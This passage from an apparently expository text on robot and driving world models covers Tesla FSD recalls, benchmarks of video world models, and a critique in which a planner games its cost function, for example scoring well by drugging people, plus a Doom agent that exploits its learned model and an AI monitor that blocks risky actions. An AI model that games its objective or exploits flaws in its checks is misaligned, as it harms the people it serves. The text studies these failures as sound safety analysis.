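Byrnes then tries to build the social terms himself, since the paper doesn't explain how. In his version, crowdworkers rate video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby people are joyful or in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and engineers then freeze the network and install it in the cost module. Byrnes points out that people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, praising the machine in their delirium, might get an excellent score. He argues that the design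 offers no strong reason to think a machine wouldn't do this to people, though he doesn't claim that it necessarily would.

The network has to score situations unlike any that the crowdworkers rated, and the trainable cost has to score plans unlike any that the machine has carried out. Because the planner searches for low costs, it tends to find cases where either is wrong. Freezing the network prevents later tampering but preserves its errors. LeCun's design might feed the cost module the latent state rather than raw video. But people would then have to label states they cannot read, and further training of the world model could change what those states mean while the cost module stayed the same.

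Byrnes admits that he is criticizing his own reconstruction, and LeCun's paper sets out research directions rather than a blueprint. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply by another writer, proposes changes to the architecture that might meet the objections. The force of the critique also depends on how much the machine can do. A delivery robot that chooses only its speed and direction cannot drug anyone, but a poorly chosen cost term could still cause smaller problems. If smiling faces lower its cost, for example, it may linger outside the children's ward while a patient waits for medicine.

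### Prediction without aims

Yoshua Bengio's proposal also removes the aims. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" with a world model that produces theories to explain data and a second component that uses those theories to answer questions. Both components include estimates of uncertainty in their output. Training rewards the system for explaining what it observes, not for imitating or pleasing people. Such a system could learn that most drivers roll through stop signs without picking up the habit itself.

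A predictor becomes part of an agent once a person or program acts on its predictions. A short program can act as a planner by using the predictor to forecast the result of each available action, then carrying out the one with the best forecast. If the program instead predicts what a typical driver would do next and does that, it is an imitator, and it copies common faults such as rolling through stop signs.

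Bengio and colleagues do expect people to act on the answers. One of the uses they propose is to check the actions of another AI system and block any whose probability of harm is too high:

$$\text{block } a \quad\text{if}\quad P(\text{harm} \mid h, a) > \tau .$$

Somebody has to define harm and choose the limit $\tau$. Suppose a car makes 100 risky decisions an hour, and the limit allows each a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone. If every decision reached the limit, the car would injure someone about once in 10,000 hours. A better predictor could not settle whether that rate is acceptable, because that is a value judgment.

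The reply therefore limits the proposal without refuting it. A predictor that gains nothing from any particular outcome has no incentive to distort its answers, and that remains valuable when people act on them. But the machine as a whole still has aims, which lie in the program around the predictor and in the people who wrote it.

### What is known about Tesla's violations

Driving offers the best-documented case of a machine with human-looking faults. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, brakes and accelerates while a person supervises. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has examined several kinds of traffic violation by the system. Their resemblance to human faults does not by itself show that FSD learned them from human drivers.

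According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), engineers designed the rolling stop, so the assumption that the car learned it from people is wrong. The function first reached customers in October 2020. It let the car pass through an all-way stop without halting, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), if seven conditions held; otherwise the car stopped. The driver had to have switched the function on, and the car had to be below that speed already. The junction had to have stop signs on all sides, and every road into it needed a limit of 30 mph or less. The system also had to have sufficient visibility and detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists.

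Tesla disabled the function in 53,822 vehicles after two meetings with NHTSA, and reported no collisions or injuries linked to it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended it, saying that "there were no safety issues" and that the car merely slowed to about 2 mph when the view was clear (Claims Journal, 2022). The recall report allows for a higher speed. The people who wrote the software had evidently decided that a common human habit was acceptable. A hand-written rule can pass a human fault on to a machine just as imitation can.

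A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) says that FSD could "infringe upon local traffic laws or customs" in four situations: it might cross an intersection after the light had been yellow for some time, stop too briefly at a stop sign, adjust its speed wrongly where the limit changed, or drive straight on from a turn-only lane. Fortune (2023) reports that NHTSA said the system might "act unsafe around intersections". Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall.

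The report at least partly explains the speeding. It attributes the car's speed in these zones to the signs it detects and to an offset from the posted limit that the driver sets. When the offset is responsible, the fault comes from a setting chosen by the supervising driver, and no learning is involved. The report doesn't explain the other situations, and it lists the cause of the defect only as "NR", for "not reported".

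Imitation became a more plausible explanation with version 12 of Tesla's FSD, which customers received in early 2024. According to the release notes, a single neural network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. FSD could then in principle have learned any habit that was common in the clips.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into red-light violations and wrong-way driving with FSD engaged, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car had run a red light. Other drivers reported that FSD crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn into a road past wrong-way signs. The investigation covers older and newer versions of FSD, so it is impossible to tell from the totals whether the change to learned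 driving made violations more common.

Several details make it less likely that the cars simply copied human drivers. Some cars came to a complete stop at the red light and then drove on while it was still red, which human drivers seldom do. Some owners alleged that the car displayed the wrong signal colour, which suggests a failure of perception. Several incidents occurred at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. A habit learned from drivers in general would more likely appear at many junctions, although repeated reports from one place don't rule out a wider problem.

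Learning could still cause a violation that no recorded driver committed. Suppose that in most recordings a waiting driver sets off just as the cars in the next lane do. A policy might learn to follow those cars instead of the light, and then pull out when only the turning lane has a green arrow. This would be causal confusion. There is no public evidence that it happened in FSD.

| Conduct | Source | Known origin |
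|---|---|---|
| Rolling through all-way stops | Tesla's 2022 recall report | Programmed, with seven conditions |
| Wrong speed where limits change | Tesla's 2023 recall report | Detected signs and a driver-set offset; no fuller cause given |
| Late crossing on yellow, very short stops, straight on from a turning lane | Tesla's 2023 recall report | Not reported |
| Running red lights, entering opposing lanes | NHTSA's 2025 investigation | Not established; some owners allege misread signals |

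NHTSA has asked Tesla questions that could narrow this down. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) cites 62 complaints, up from 44 in October, and demands a timeline for every crash, beginning 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla must state how the system classified the signal, whether that classification was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. If the system recognized a red light and planned to drive through it, misperception does not explain the violation. The agency also asks for causes and failure mechanisms, but it does not ask specifically whether FSD learned the conduct from recorded drivers.

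NHTSA (2026) also asked Tesla how many miles people drove with FSD engaged, and gave it until 23 February 2026 to answer. That figure is needed to turn the complaints into a rate and compare it with the rate for human drivers. No published finding from the investigation attributes the violations to imitation. A separate NHTSA investigation, which is further along, concerns how FSD performs in poor visibility, a matter of perception.

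When one of Tesla's driverless taxis breaks a traffic rule, a supervising driver cannot be the cause. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025) reports that within days of the service's launch in Austin, NHTSA asked Tesla about speeding and use of a wrong lane. In October 2026, the agency began to review a petition alleging that the taxis speed through active school zones. The evidence so far is thin. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, counts three social media videos and four incidents, with no crashes, in a fleet that the agency puts at about 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. If the allegation is true, the cause could be a company speed setting, a missed sign or a habit learned from drivers who ignore school zones, and nobody can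 tell which from videos filmed outside the cars.

A developer could test for imitation directly by training two otherwise identical policies, one on all the clips and one without those that show the violation, and running both through the same junctions in simulation. If only the first policy broke the rule, the clips showing the violation would be the likely cause. Tesla has the clips for this experiment, but outsiders do not.

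### Requests that a robot should refuse

Machines can also absorb prejudice from recorded material. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) tested a simulated robot arm whose vision relied on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the internet. They placed blocks with photographs of faces in front of the arm and gave it 62 commands, such as to pack "the doctor" or "the criminal" into a box. The sensible response was to do nothing, because a face shows neither a person's job nor a criminal record.

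The arm acted anyway, and when told to pack the criminal, it chose Black men about 10% more often than white men. It also chose Latino men as janitors about 10% more often than white men, and chose women as doctors less often than men. CLIP had learned which words accompany which faces online. These associations may describe the internet accurately, but they led the robot to discriminate because its control software acted on the best match and had no way to decline.

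Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2025) put similar questions to language models of the kind developers use to direct robots. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* reports that the models labelled some groups untrustworthy, including people described as "mute", but not people described as "able-bodied". Models also accepted harmful tasks, such as taking away a person's mobility aid. The models gave written answers and did not control a robot. Newer models may do better, since an early version of the study appeared in 2024.

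*Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), by Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced the ASIMOV benchmark to measure this kind of judgement on a larger scale. The researchers used real images and hospital injury reports to generate undesirable situations, then compared models' verdicts with people's. They also had a model write lists of rules, called constitutions, and amend them when a rule handled a case badly. With the best of these lists, models agreed with people in 84.3% of cases, a higher rate than with human-written rules or no rules.

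ASIMOV-2.0, which appeared later in 2025, adds generated videos in which a safe scene turns dangerous, so researchers can also test whether a model recognises that it should intervene. An October 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues still lists ASIMOV as a representative safety evaluation.

A high score would be necessary for a household robot but far from sufficient. The benchmark tests whether a model recognises that handing hot coffee to a toddler is a bad idea, but not whether the robot's motor commands follow from that judgement or whether the world model correctly predicts where the coffee will spill. A system can also recognise a danger when asked about it but never consider it while working.

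### Removing the faults

The most direct remedy is to delete bad examples before training. This does more harm than one would expect from the number of clips deleted, because the remaining clips are not a representative sample. Suppose drivers stop fully at a stop sign mainly when someone is crossing. After developers delete the rolling stops, nearly every remaining clip shows a pedestrian. The policy may then learn to stop for pedestrians and have no clear example of what to do at an empty junction.

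Filtering out clips of drivers who run red lights improves the policy but weakens the world model, which has to predict other drivers who do so and the crashes that may follow. Developers can keep such clips for prediction and exclude them from imitation, but only if they train the two functions separately or label the clips. This is difficult with a world-action model that learns scene and action together from unlabelled video.

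Developers can instead add rules, as terms in an objective function, as a written constitution or as a check on each action before the robot carries it out. A rule against entering an intersection on red applies even when good examples are rare. But the car has to see the light correctly, and the rule needs exceptions, for instance when a police officer waves traffic through. Each exception adds conditions that may fail. The rolling stop had seven conditions, and several depended on the car detecting everyone nearby. Developers who write rules also decide disputed questions of conduct in advance, often without input from the people who will share the road with the machine.

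The remaining option is to learn from corrections. A supervising driver takes over when the car does something wrong, and developers train the policy on what the driver did instead. This supplies examples from the situations the car gets into, which recordings of human driving may lack. But someone has to be present when the car makes mistakes and have enough time to react. NHTSA notes that some cars moved into an opposing lane with little warning or opportunity for the driver to intervene. Corrections also depend on the supervisor's own standards. A driver who habitually rolls through stop signs has no reason to take over when the car does the same, so supervisors are least likely to correct the faults that are most common among people.

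## When are a world model's predictions dangerously wrong?

Good habits and well-chosen aims do not protect anyone if the machine mispredicts the effects of its actions. Suppose the hospital robot's cost function heavily penalises touching people. If its world model wrongly predicts that the woman with the phone will have stepped aside, the penalty adds nothing to the predicted cost of driving on, so the robot keeps going.

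A model's average error is a poor measure of how often its predictions are dangerously wrong. Suppose ten of 100,000 test clips end in a collision. A model that never predicts a collision is right about collisions in 99.99% of the clips but misses every accident. Rare events therefore have as little effect on an average test score as they do on training.

A dangerous error can also involve very few pixels. In a frame of 640 by 480 pixels, a gripper that has closed around a cup's handle may differ from one that has closed just beside it by a strip 5 pixels wide and 40 high. That is 200 of 307,200 pixels, or less than 0.07% of the frame. Predicting the wrong grip would hardly change the pixel error, but a robot acting on that prediction could knock the cup over.

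Mistakes of the same size also differ in their consequences. A robot stops unnecessarily if it wrongly predicts a collision, but it may hit someone if it wrongly predicts a clear path. For reasons like this, Wang and colleagues argue that we can't infer a world model's safety from its predictive accuracy alone.

### Vanishing objects and impossible motion

Some errors are visible to anyone who watches the predicted video. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng et al., 2025) collects examples from six video models, five that generate driving scenes and one that generates scenes with a robot arm. In a clip from Open-Sora Plan, a blue car abruptly appears from behind a truck. In one from Vista, a car changes direction between one frame and the next, and traffic lights then float in the air. In one from Cosmos, a truck crosses a junction where the signals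 contradict each other. The robot model was instructed to show a red object being taken out of a pot and put on a burner, but in its video the arm moves only the lid, and the pot contains no red object.

How absurd an error looks does not reliably indicate how dangerous it is. A floating traffic light may be harmless if the planner needs only its colour. The blue car is a more serious error because a planner relying on the earlier frames would have treated the space behind the truck as empty.

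The researchers used other AI models to score the videos from 1 to 4, where 4 means realistic. The six averages ranged from 2.3 to 2.7. Every model scored lowest, between 1.8 and 2.2, on temporal consistency, which covers objects that appear, vanish or change without reason. They scored highest, between 3.0 and 3.2, on matching the prompt. Baraldi and colleagues consider human judgement more reliable than these automatic scores, and newer models may do better.

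*WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five physical laws it obeys. Objects must not start moving without a force, deform irregularly, pass through one another or float, and liquids must flow naturally. For a robot near people, objects passing through one another is the worst of these violations, because if the predicted gripper slides through a person's hand, the video may show no impact for a safety check to detect.

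Baraldi and colleagues also tested systems that output movements, which they also call world models, although several are policies in the sense used here. In simulation, Octo moved the right object in 47.9% of 288 familiar tasks, but put it on the target in only 16.0%. On 75 tasks with new instructions, such as placing a cube to the right of a plate, it moved the right object in 16% and never reached the target. MILE, a driving system, steered into the oncoming lane in one simulated scene, and in another it hit a car that was also driven by MILE. This behaviour was unsafe, but the tests do not show whether a wrong prediction caused it.

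### Errors that grow over a rollout

A mistake that is harmless after one step of a rollout can become dangerous after several. Let $e_k$ be the error in a predicted position after $k$ steps. Suppose each step adds a new error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$. Starting from a correct position,

$$e_{k+1} \le L\,e_k + \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_k \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1} \quad (L \neq 1).$$

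If the corridor model adds 2 centimetres of error at each half-second step and existing errors keep their size ($L = 1$), the woman's predicted position is off by up to 12 centimetres after six steps. If existing errors grow by half at each step ($L = 1.5$), the limit is 42 centimetres, which can be the difference between a near miss and a collision. If they halve at each step ($L = 0.5$), the total stays below 4 centimetres.

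The value of $L$ depends on the situation as well as the model. A ball in a bowl settles in the same place wherever it starts, so small errors disappear. A cup half over the edge of a table either stays or falls, and an error of a few millimetres in its position can change which one the model predicts. Contact often makes outcomes this sensitive, so a model can be reliable while a robot arm moves through the air and become unreliable when the arm touches something.

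Baraldi and colleagues suspected that longer clips would contain more faults, but their comparison is inconclusive. Panacea, which generates 8 frames, averaged 2.6, and three models with longer clips averaged between 2.3 and 2.5. Yet MagicDriveDiT, which can generate 129 frames, had the highest average, 2.7. It also receives extra information, such as boxes marking where road users are, including future positions that a planner would not have. PEVA, the model of first-person movement described earlier, allows a cleaner comparison because only one model is involved. Its error score more than doubled between 1 and 16 seconds.

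### Accidents missing from the video

A video model can show a dangerous action without its consequence. If a robot drops frozen food into hot oil, the oil may splatter violently and catch fire. *ICAT* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) reports that several video models showed ordinary cooking instead.

Their benchmark, also called ICAT, has 909 such cases set in homes, laboratories and factories. The researchers condensed incident reports and safety guidance into 350 entries, each recording what triggers a hazard, what follows and how to prevent it. For each setting and type of robot, a program retrieved the five closest entries, and a language model used them to write a scene, an instruction and an explanation of the danger. The instruction can reverse a safety rule, so that advice to thaw and dry food before frying becomes an instruction to drop frozen shrimp into the oil. An image generator drew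 the opening scene, and people rejected more than a third of the pictures because a critical detail was missing or out of place.

Of the 350 entries, 42 come from incident reports and 308 from safety standards and guidance, so most cases are plausible violations of safety rules rather than reconstructions of accidents.

Six video systems received the picture and the instruction but not the expected outcome. Each generated eight videos per case, and the best one counted. Three people judged whether the video preserved the scene, showed the action and ended in the right kind of accident with about the right severity. Google's Veo 3.1 met all three conditions in 13.3% of cases, OpenAI's Sora 2 in 7.4%, and the other four systems in none.

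Some of these failures occurred because the video never showed the dangerous action. To exclude these, Lai and colleagues looked only at cases where the scene and action were right. Veo 3.1 then showed the expected accident in 121 of 515 cases (23.5%), and Sora 2 in 67 of 387 (17.3%). Three systems that the researchers ran on their own computers, including the robot model WoW, had between 229 and 283 such cases each, and none of their selected videos showed even a partial sign of the expected accident.

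Frozen food does not always set oil on fire, so a score of 100% would be the wrong target, but taking the best of eight videos allows for this. A system that always got the scene and action right, and gave the accident a 25% chance in each video, would show it in at least one of the eight videos 90% of the time. Of the 1,385 videos with the right scene and action but no expected accident, only 117 showed a different plausible hazard, and the rest continued harmlessly.

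The systems can draw many of these accidents when the prompt describes the outcome, so the failures are not just due to an inability to draw flames. Commercial restrictions may partly explain them. Sora 2 refused 42% of requests, and the prompts for 214 cases had to be reworded. A company may reasonably train a film-making tool to avoid showing injuries, but a robot that uses the tool as a simulator needs it to show them. The three locally run systems had no moderation on a company's servers, so such moderation cannot explain their results. Some clips may also have ended too early to show the accident, although 94% of the documented hazards begin within three seconds of the action.

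Lai and colleagues made 72 pairs of cases that differed in whether the situation was safe or risky. Where the scene and action were right in both versions, the two best systems showed hazards more often in the risky one, Veo 3.1 by 20.6 percentage points and Sora 2 by 15.4. A developer could use that difference as a warning signal, but it would miss many accidents.

### Predicted success for failing actions

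The most damaging error for a robot developer may be a convincing video of a task that in reality fails. Optimism bias is a model's tendency to predict success for actions that in fact fail. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, define it as the probability

$$\mathrm{OB} = P\big(\hat v^- \text{ shows success} \mid a^- \text{ fails in reality}\big),$$

where $a^-$ is a failing action sequence and $\hat v^-$ is the video the model predicts for it. They report $1 - \mathrm{OB}$, called failure preservation, so a higher score is better.

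Researchers produce failing actions by taking a recording of a successful attempt, keeping the first frame and changing the robot's movements. The robot then grips too weakly, lets go too early, tilts its wrist, reaches too far, lets an object slip while carrying it, or shakes on contact. If the gripper releases a cup halfway to the tray, the cup should fall, but a model that overpredicts success may show it standing on the tray.

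Yang and colleagues blame the training data, from which developers often discard failures. The opening image then almost always leads to success, so the model can learn to predict success regardless of the action it receives, much as with the simulated expert data described earlier.

The benchmark tests 12 versions of world models and video generators. Vision-language models rate the videos, and Yang and colleagues report that these ratings agreed with people's in over 85% of held-out cases. The human annotations cover 906 videos. The table gives scores out of 100 for nine of the versions. "GR1" means a version was further trained on recordings of a humanoid robot, and 2B and 14B mean 2 and 14 billion parameters.

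| Model | Input | Consistency when hidden | Physical rules | Ordinary tasks completed | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Motor commands | 58.7 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo 14B | Motor commands | 79.0 | 7.8 | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Motor commands | 64.0 | 25.5 | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Motor commands | 68.3 | 22.7 | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | Motor commands | 51.0 | 17.0 | 68.0 | 17.5 |
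| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Motor commands | 53.7 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 15.4 |
| Wan 2.1 14B | Text | 67.3 | 18.1 | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| Happy Horse | Text | 94.0 | 12.7 | 96.0 | 56.4 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100.0 | 14.6 | 100.0 | 35.9 |

Doing well on ordinary tasks did not make a model reliable at predicting failure. Kling completed every ordinary task but preserved failure in only 35.9% of cases. Training the smaller DreamDojo on the humanoid's recordings raised task completion from 14% to 92% but lowered failure preservation from 48.7% to 23.1%. A developer who checked only ordinary tasks would have seen a large improvement and missed this decline.

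The test's results call for caution for three reasons. A model that rarely produces a recognisable success will preserve many failures by accident, which may raise Wan 2.1's score. Text-driven models are given a written description of the botched movement, so their task is easier than that of models that must infer it from motor commands. Nearly all the failure scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 cases per model. If so, the fall from 23.1 to 12.8 between the two sizes of DreamDojo-GR1 would be a difference of four cases.

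### Repair with real failures

If the bias arises because the training data lacks failures, adding them should reduce it. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CureWM, a method that repairs a released model without changing its architecture or loss.

CureWM copies a successful demonstration and distorts the action from a chosen moment onwards, mildly in some copies and severely in others. The robot or a simulator then carries out every copy to check the outcome, because a distorted action can still succeed. CureWM trains the model further on both the failures and the successes, along with the original data, so the model can learn how different actions from the same starting point lead to different results.

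The main simulated test used LIBERO, a collection of tabletop tasks in four suites. The model, Cosmos Policy, gives each action sequence a value between 0 and 1, and a value above 0.5 counted as predicted success. A comparison model trained further on the official data alone predicted success for about 80% of 484 failing sequences from the LIBERO-Goal suite. Four separately trained CureWM models did so for 30% to 43%, with a mean of 38%.

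A low optimism bias can be misleading, because a model that predicts failure for every action has none. Xu and colleagues therefore also counted false alarms, which are successful actions that the model predicted would fail. They also calculated a ranking score, the probability that the model assigns a higher value to a randomly chosen successful action than to a randomly chosen failing one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table compares the model trained on the official data with the main CureWM model.

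| LIBERO suite | Success predicted for failing actions | False alarms | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 31.0% → 38.0% | 0.495 → 0.743 |
| Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 36.3% → 35.0% | 0.522 → 0.629 |
| Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 57.4% → 59.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99.1% → 99.4% | 0.483 → 0.493 |

On LIBERO-10, the repaired model predicted success for only 2.5% of failing actions, but it also predicted failure for 99.4% of successful ones (its false-alarm rate), so its predictions did not distinguish success from failure. CureWM did not cause this, since the released model already had a false-alarm rate of 99.7%. One possible cause is that the training targets discount success by the number of steps remaining, and LIBERO-10 consists of longer tasks. A developer who reported only optimism would have ranked this suite as the safest of the four.

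Training can also reduce a model's optimism without the model learning much about which actions work. When Xu and colleagues labelled all the distorted actions as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded, the model's average value for successful actions dropped to 0.147, compared with 0.582 for CureWM.

The kind of failure used in training also mattered. The researchers compared 140 failures made by distorting demonstrations with 140 from the robot's policy acting by itself. After training on the distorted demonstrations, the model assigned successful actions values that were on average 0.124 higher than those of failing ones, compared with only 0.014 after training on the policy's own failures. Each distorted demonstration shares its opening movements with a success, which may make the decisive difference easier to learn. But the two sets also differed in the types and timing of the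 failures, so the experiment does not prove this explanation.

One version of a video model called Ctrl-World was trained on 31 successful runs of a physical robot arm picking up and placing a cup. The CureWM version was also trained on 90 failures and 24 successes from distorted actions. Over two rounds of testing on failing actions, the first version's predicted final image was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure in 27 of 30 cases (90%), compared with 10 of 30 (33%) for CureWM. For a second CureWM model, the count was 12 of 30.

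Three people judged videos of the failing actions from the first round without knowing which model had made which video. By majority vote, the unrepaired model showed success in 8 of 15 cases and CureWM in none. By the image measure, the counts were 13 and 6. The judges therefore confirmed that CureWM was an improvement, but the image measure had overstated how often both models predicted success.

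So far, the repair has worked only in a narrow range of cases. Of the 484 simulated failures, 431 came from demonstrations that were also in the official training data. Repair on the cup task did not carry over to picking up a cube. Better predictions also do not automatically produce better actions. In RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, training on failed grasps widened the gap between predicted values but cut the robot's success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. Longer training recovered most of the lost success.

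The method also needs someone to carry out the failing actions, which is easy with a cup but not with distracted visitors. For failures that involve people, developers would have to rely on simulators, dummies or rare accident recordings, and these experiments don't show how well such substitutes would work.

### Does scale cure these errors?

Some researchers expect larger models and more video to remove physical errors. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They generated videos of simple shapes moving, falling and colliding according to exact physical laws, trained video models on them, and measured the shapes' speeds in the predicted videos.

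A model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, predicted the motion of a ball at constant speed with an error of 0.012 when the ball's speed and size were within the training range. This was close to perfect, since the measuring method alone produced an error of 0.010. When the ball's speed or size was outside the training range, the error was 0.427. More data and larger models did not reduce this error.

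More training data made predictions about new combinations of familiar objects more physically plausible. In this experiment, each video showed four of eight kinds of object. Training covered 60 of the 70 possible combinations, and testing used the other ten. As the training set grew from 600,000 to 6 million videos, the share of physically implausible predictions fell from 67% to 10%.

The models seemed to copy the most similar training example instead of applying a law. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model could make a slow ball reverse direction with no physical cause. If the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares, a red square could turn into a ball. When properties conflicted, the models gave most weight to colour, then size, speed and shape. That order is a problem for a robot, because speed and shape determine which objects collide. But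 these were small models trained on simple animations, and the experiment cannot show what a far larger model learns from real video.

Optimists point to such larger models. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says video generators learn physical principles just by observing huge amounts of video, and gives the example of a Veo 3 clip in which a basketball bounces down a staircase with realistic gravity and momentum. Kang and colleagues would also expect this clip to look realistic, because bouncing balls are common in videos, so it doesn't show whether the model has learned a physical law or a familiar pattern.

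*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) also finds physical coherence in leading generators, but questions where it comes from. When an apple falls in a generated video, the model may have learned how apples move, or it may be following a prompt that mentions falling. The hazard tests by Lai and colleagues suggest that the prompt matters a great deal, since the systems showed many accidents when asked to but usually left them out when the prompt described only the action.

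Scores that Yang and colleagues published in 2026 suggest that scale reduces some errors but not others. In the original DreamDojo, the larger model was much better at keeping objects unchanged while they were hidden (79.0 against 58.7). The commercial systems Happy Horse and Kling nearly solved this problem, but their developers do not disclose the models' sizes, so scale may not be the reason. On physical rules such as steady acceleration in a fall, no version scored above 25.5, and the larger models did about as well as the smaller ones. Some of these measurements come from an automatic tracker, whose mistakes may account for part of the shortfall.

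Larger models did not show less optimism bias. The larger version of the original DreamDojo preserved far fewer failures than the smaller one, and in the other two pairs the larger and smaller models differed by only a few cases. This fits the explanation that the training data lack failures, because a larger model trained on the same successes has no more information about what happens after a bad grip. The head-camera study described earlier found a similar limit with handled objects.

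*World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current video models capture regularities that usually agree with physics but do not enforce physical laws. It suggests combining them with explicit physical rules, three-dimensional scene models or conventional simulators, and leaves open whether passive video can ever be enough. For safety, much depends on how an emergency differs from the recordings. More data may well help if the emergency combines familiar things in a new way, such as a van meeting a bicycle at an unfamiliar junction. More data would add little if the model has to predict the result of an action that the people in the recordings almost never took. For example, porters almost never keep a trolley at the same speed as it approaches a distracted person, so another year of footage of their work would contain few examples of it.

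## What goes wrong when a machine picks actions by their predicted outcomes?

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the actions whose outcomes a model had to predict. A planner chooses actions itself, by picking the one with the best predicted outcome. That action may be the best one, or the model may overestimate how well it will turn out. Model exploitation means choosing actions that score well only because the model is wrong about them.

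A more accurate model reduces this problem but not a second one. If the planner's objective depends on what a camera will show, an action that changes only the picture can score as well as one that changes the situation, even when the model predicts every frame correctly.

### Why a search finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a planner compares 100 actions that are all equally good. The model's score for action $i$ is

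$$\hat u_i = \mu + e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the true value and the errors $e_i$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model is right on average, since it underrates about as many actions as it overrates. But the planner always takes the action with the largest error. Among 100 such errors, the largest is about 2.5 on average, so the model overrates the chosen action by about 2.5. With 10 actions the figure is about 1.5, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2. Bidders at auctions know this effect as the winner's curse, because the highest bid often comes from whoever overestimated the prize most.

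In this example the planner loses nothing, because every action is equally good. It does lose when the model's errors are largest for actions that are also worse. Suppose 90 ordinary actions have a true value of 0, and the model's errors about them have a standard deviation of only 0.1. Ten other actions have poor support and a true value of −1, and the errors about them have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking ordinary action will score about 0.25. The chance that at least one of the ten bad actions scores higher is

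$$1 - \Phi(1.25)^{10} \approx 0.67,$$

where $\Phi(1.25)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable stays below 1.25. The planner therefore picks a bad action about two times in three. If it searched 100 such actions instead of ten, it would pick a bad one almost every time.

Considering more actions can improve a planner's choice even when the model's predictions contain errors. If errors are equally large for all actions, and the actions' true values vary as much as the errors do, going from 10 to 100 candidates raises the true value of the chosen action from about 1.1 to 1.8, although the model also overrates that action by more.

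This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and average zero, which is rarely true. Neighbouring actions tend to share their errors, so 100 similar actions offer fewer than 100 independent chances of a large mistake. But robot world models also tend to overestimate success, which makes the problem worse. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted success rates with those in a physics simulator for 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The line that best fitted the existing models' predictions was $y = 0.919x + 0.087$, where $x$ is the true success rate. By that line, a policy that always fails would seem to succeed about 9% of the time, mostly because the models showed completed tasks after failed grasps.

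### A game in which the monsters stopped firing

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an agent that exploited its world model. The agent plays a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at it. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the world model on recordings of a player that moved at random, then trained a small policy using only the model's predictions.

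In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the policy found a way of moving that kept the predicted monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the policy moved in a way that made it disappear. This doesn't work in the real game. The policy also received the model's internal memory as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the internal state of the game's software. They think this made it easier for the policy to find movements that manipulated the model.

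Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the learned game less predictable. The model outputs a probability distribution over the next latent state, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the program samples from it. They trained policies at five temperatures and then tested each policy in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
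|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policies survived almost to the end of the learned game but did slightly worse than random movement in the real one. At 0.10, the model never switched to the outcome in which a monster fires, so the monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Every policy therefore looked excellent in the learned game without needing a trick.

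Extra randomness makes exploits unreliable, because a sequence of moves that removes a fireball in one rollout may fail in the next. Too much randomness makes the learned game too hard to learn from. The best randomness setting, 1.15, produced a policy that did better in the real game than in the learned one, although its scores varied widely (standard deviation 556).

Developers can find out which temperature works only by comparing scores in the real game, which is safe in Doom because dying there harms no one. Developers of the hospital robot could not choose a temperature this way, because the versions they tested could hit visitors. Adding randomness also provides no information about actions that are missing from the recordings.

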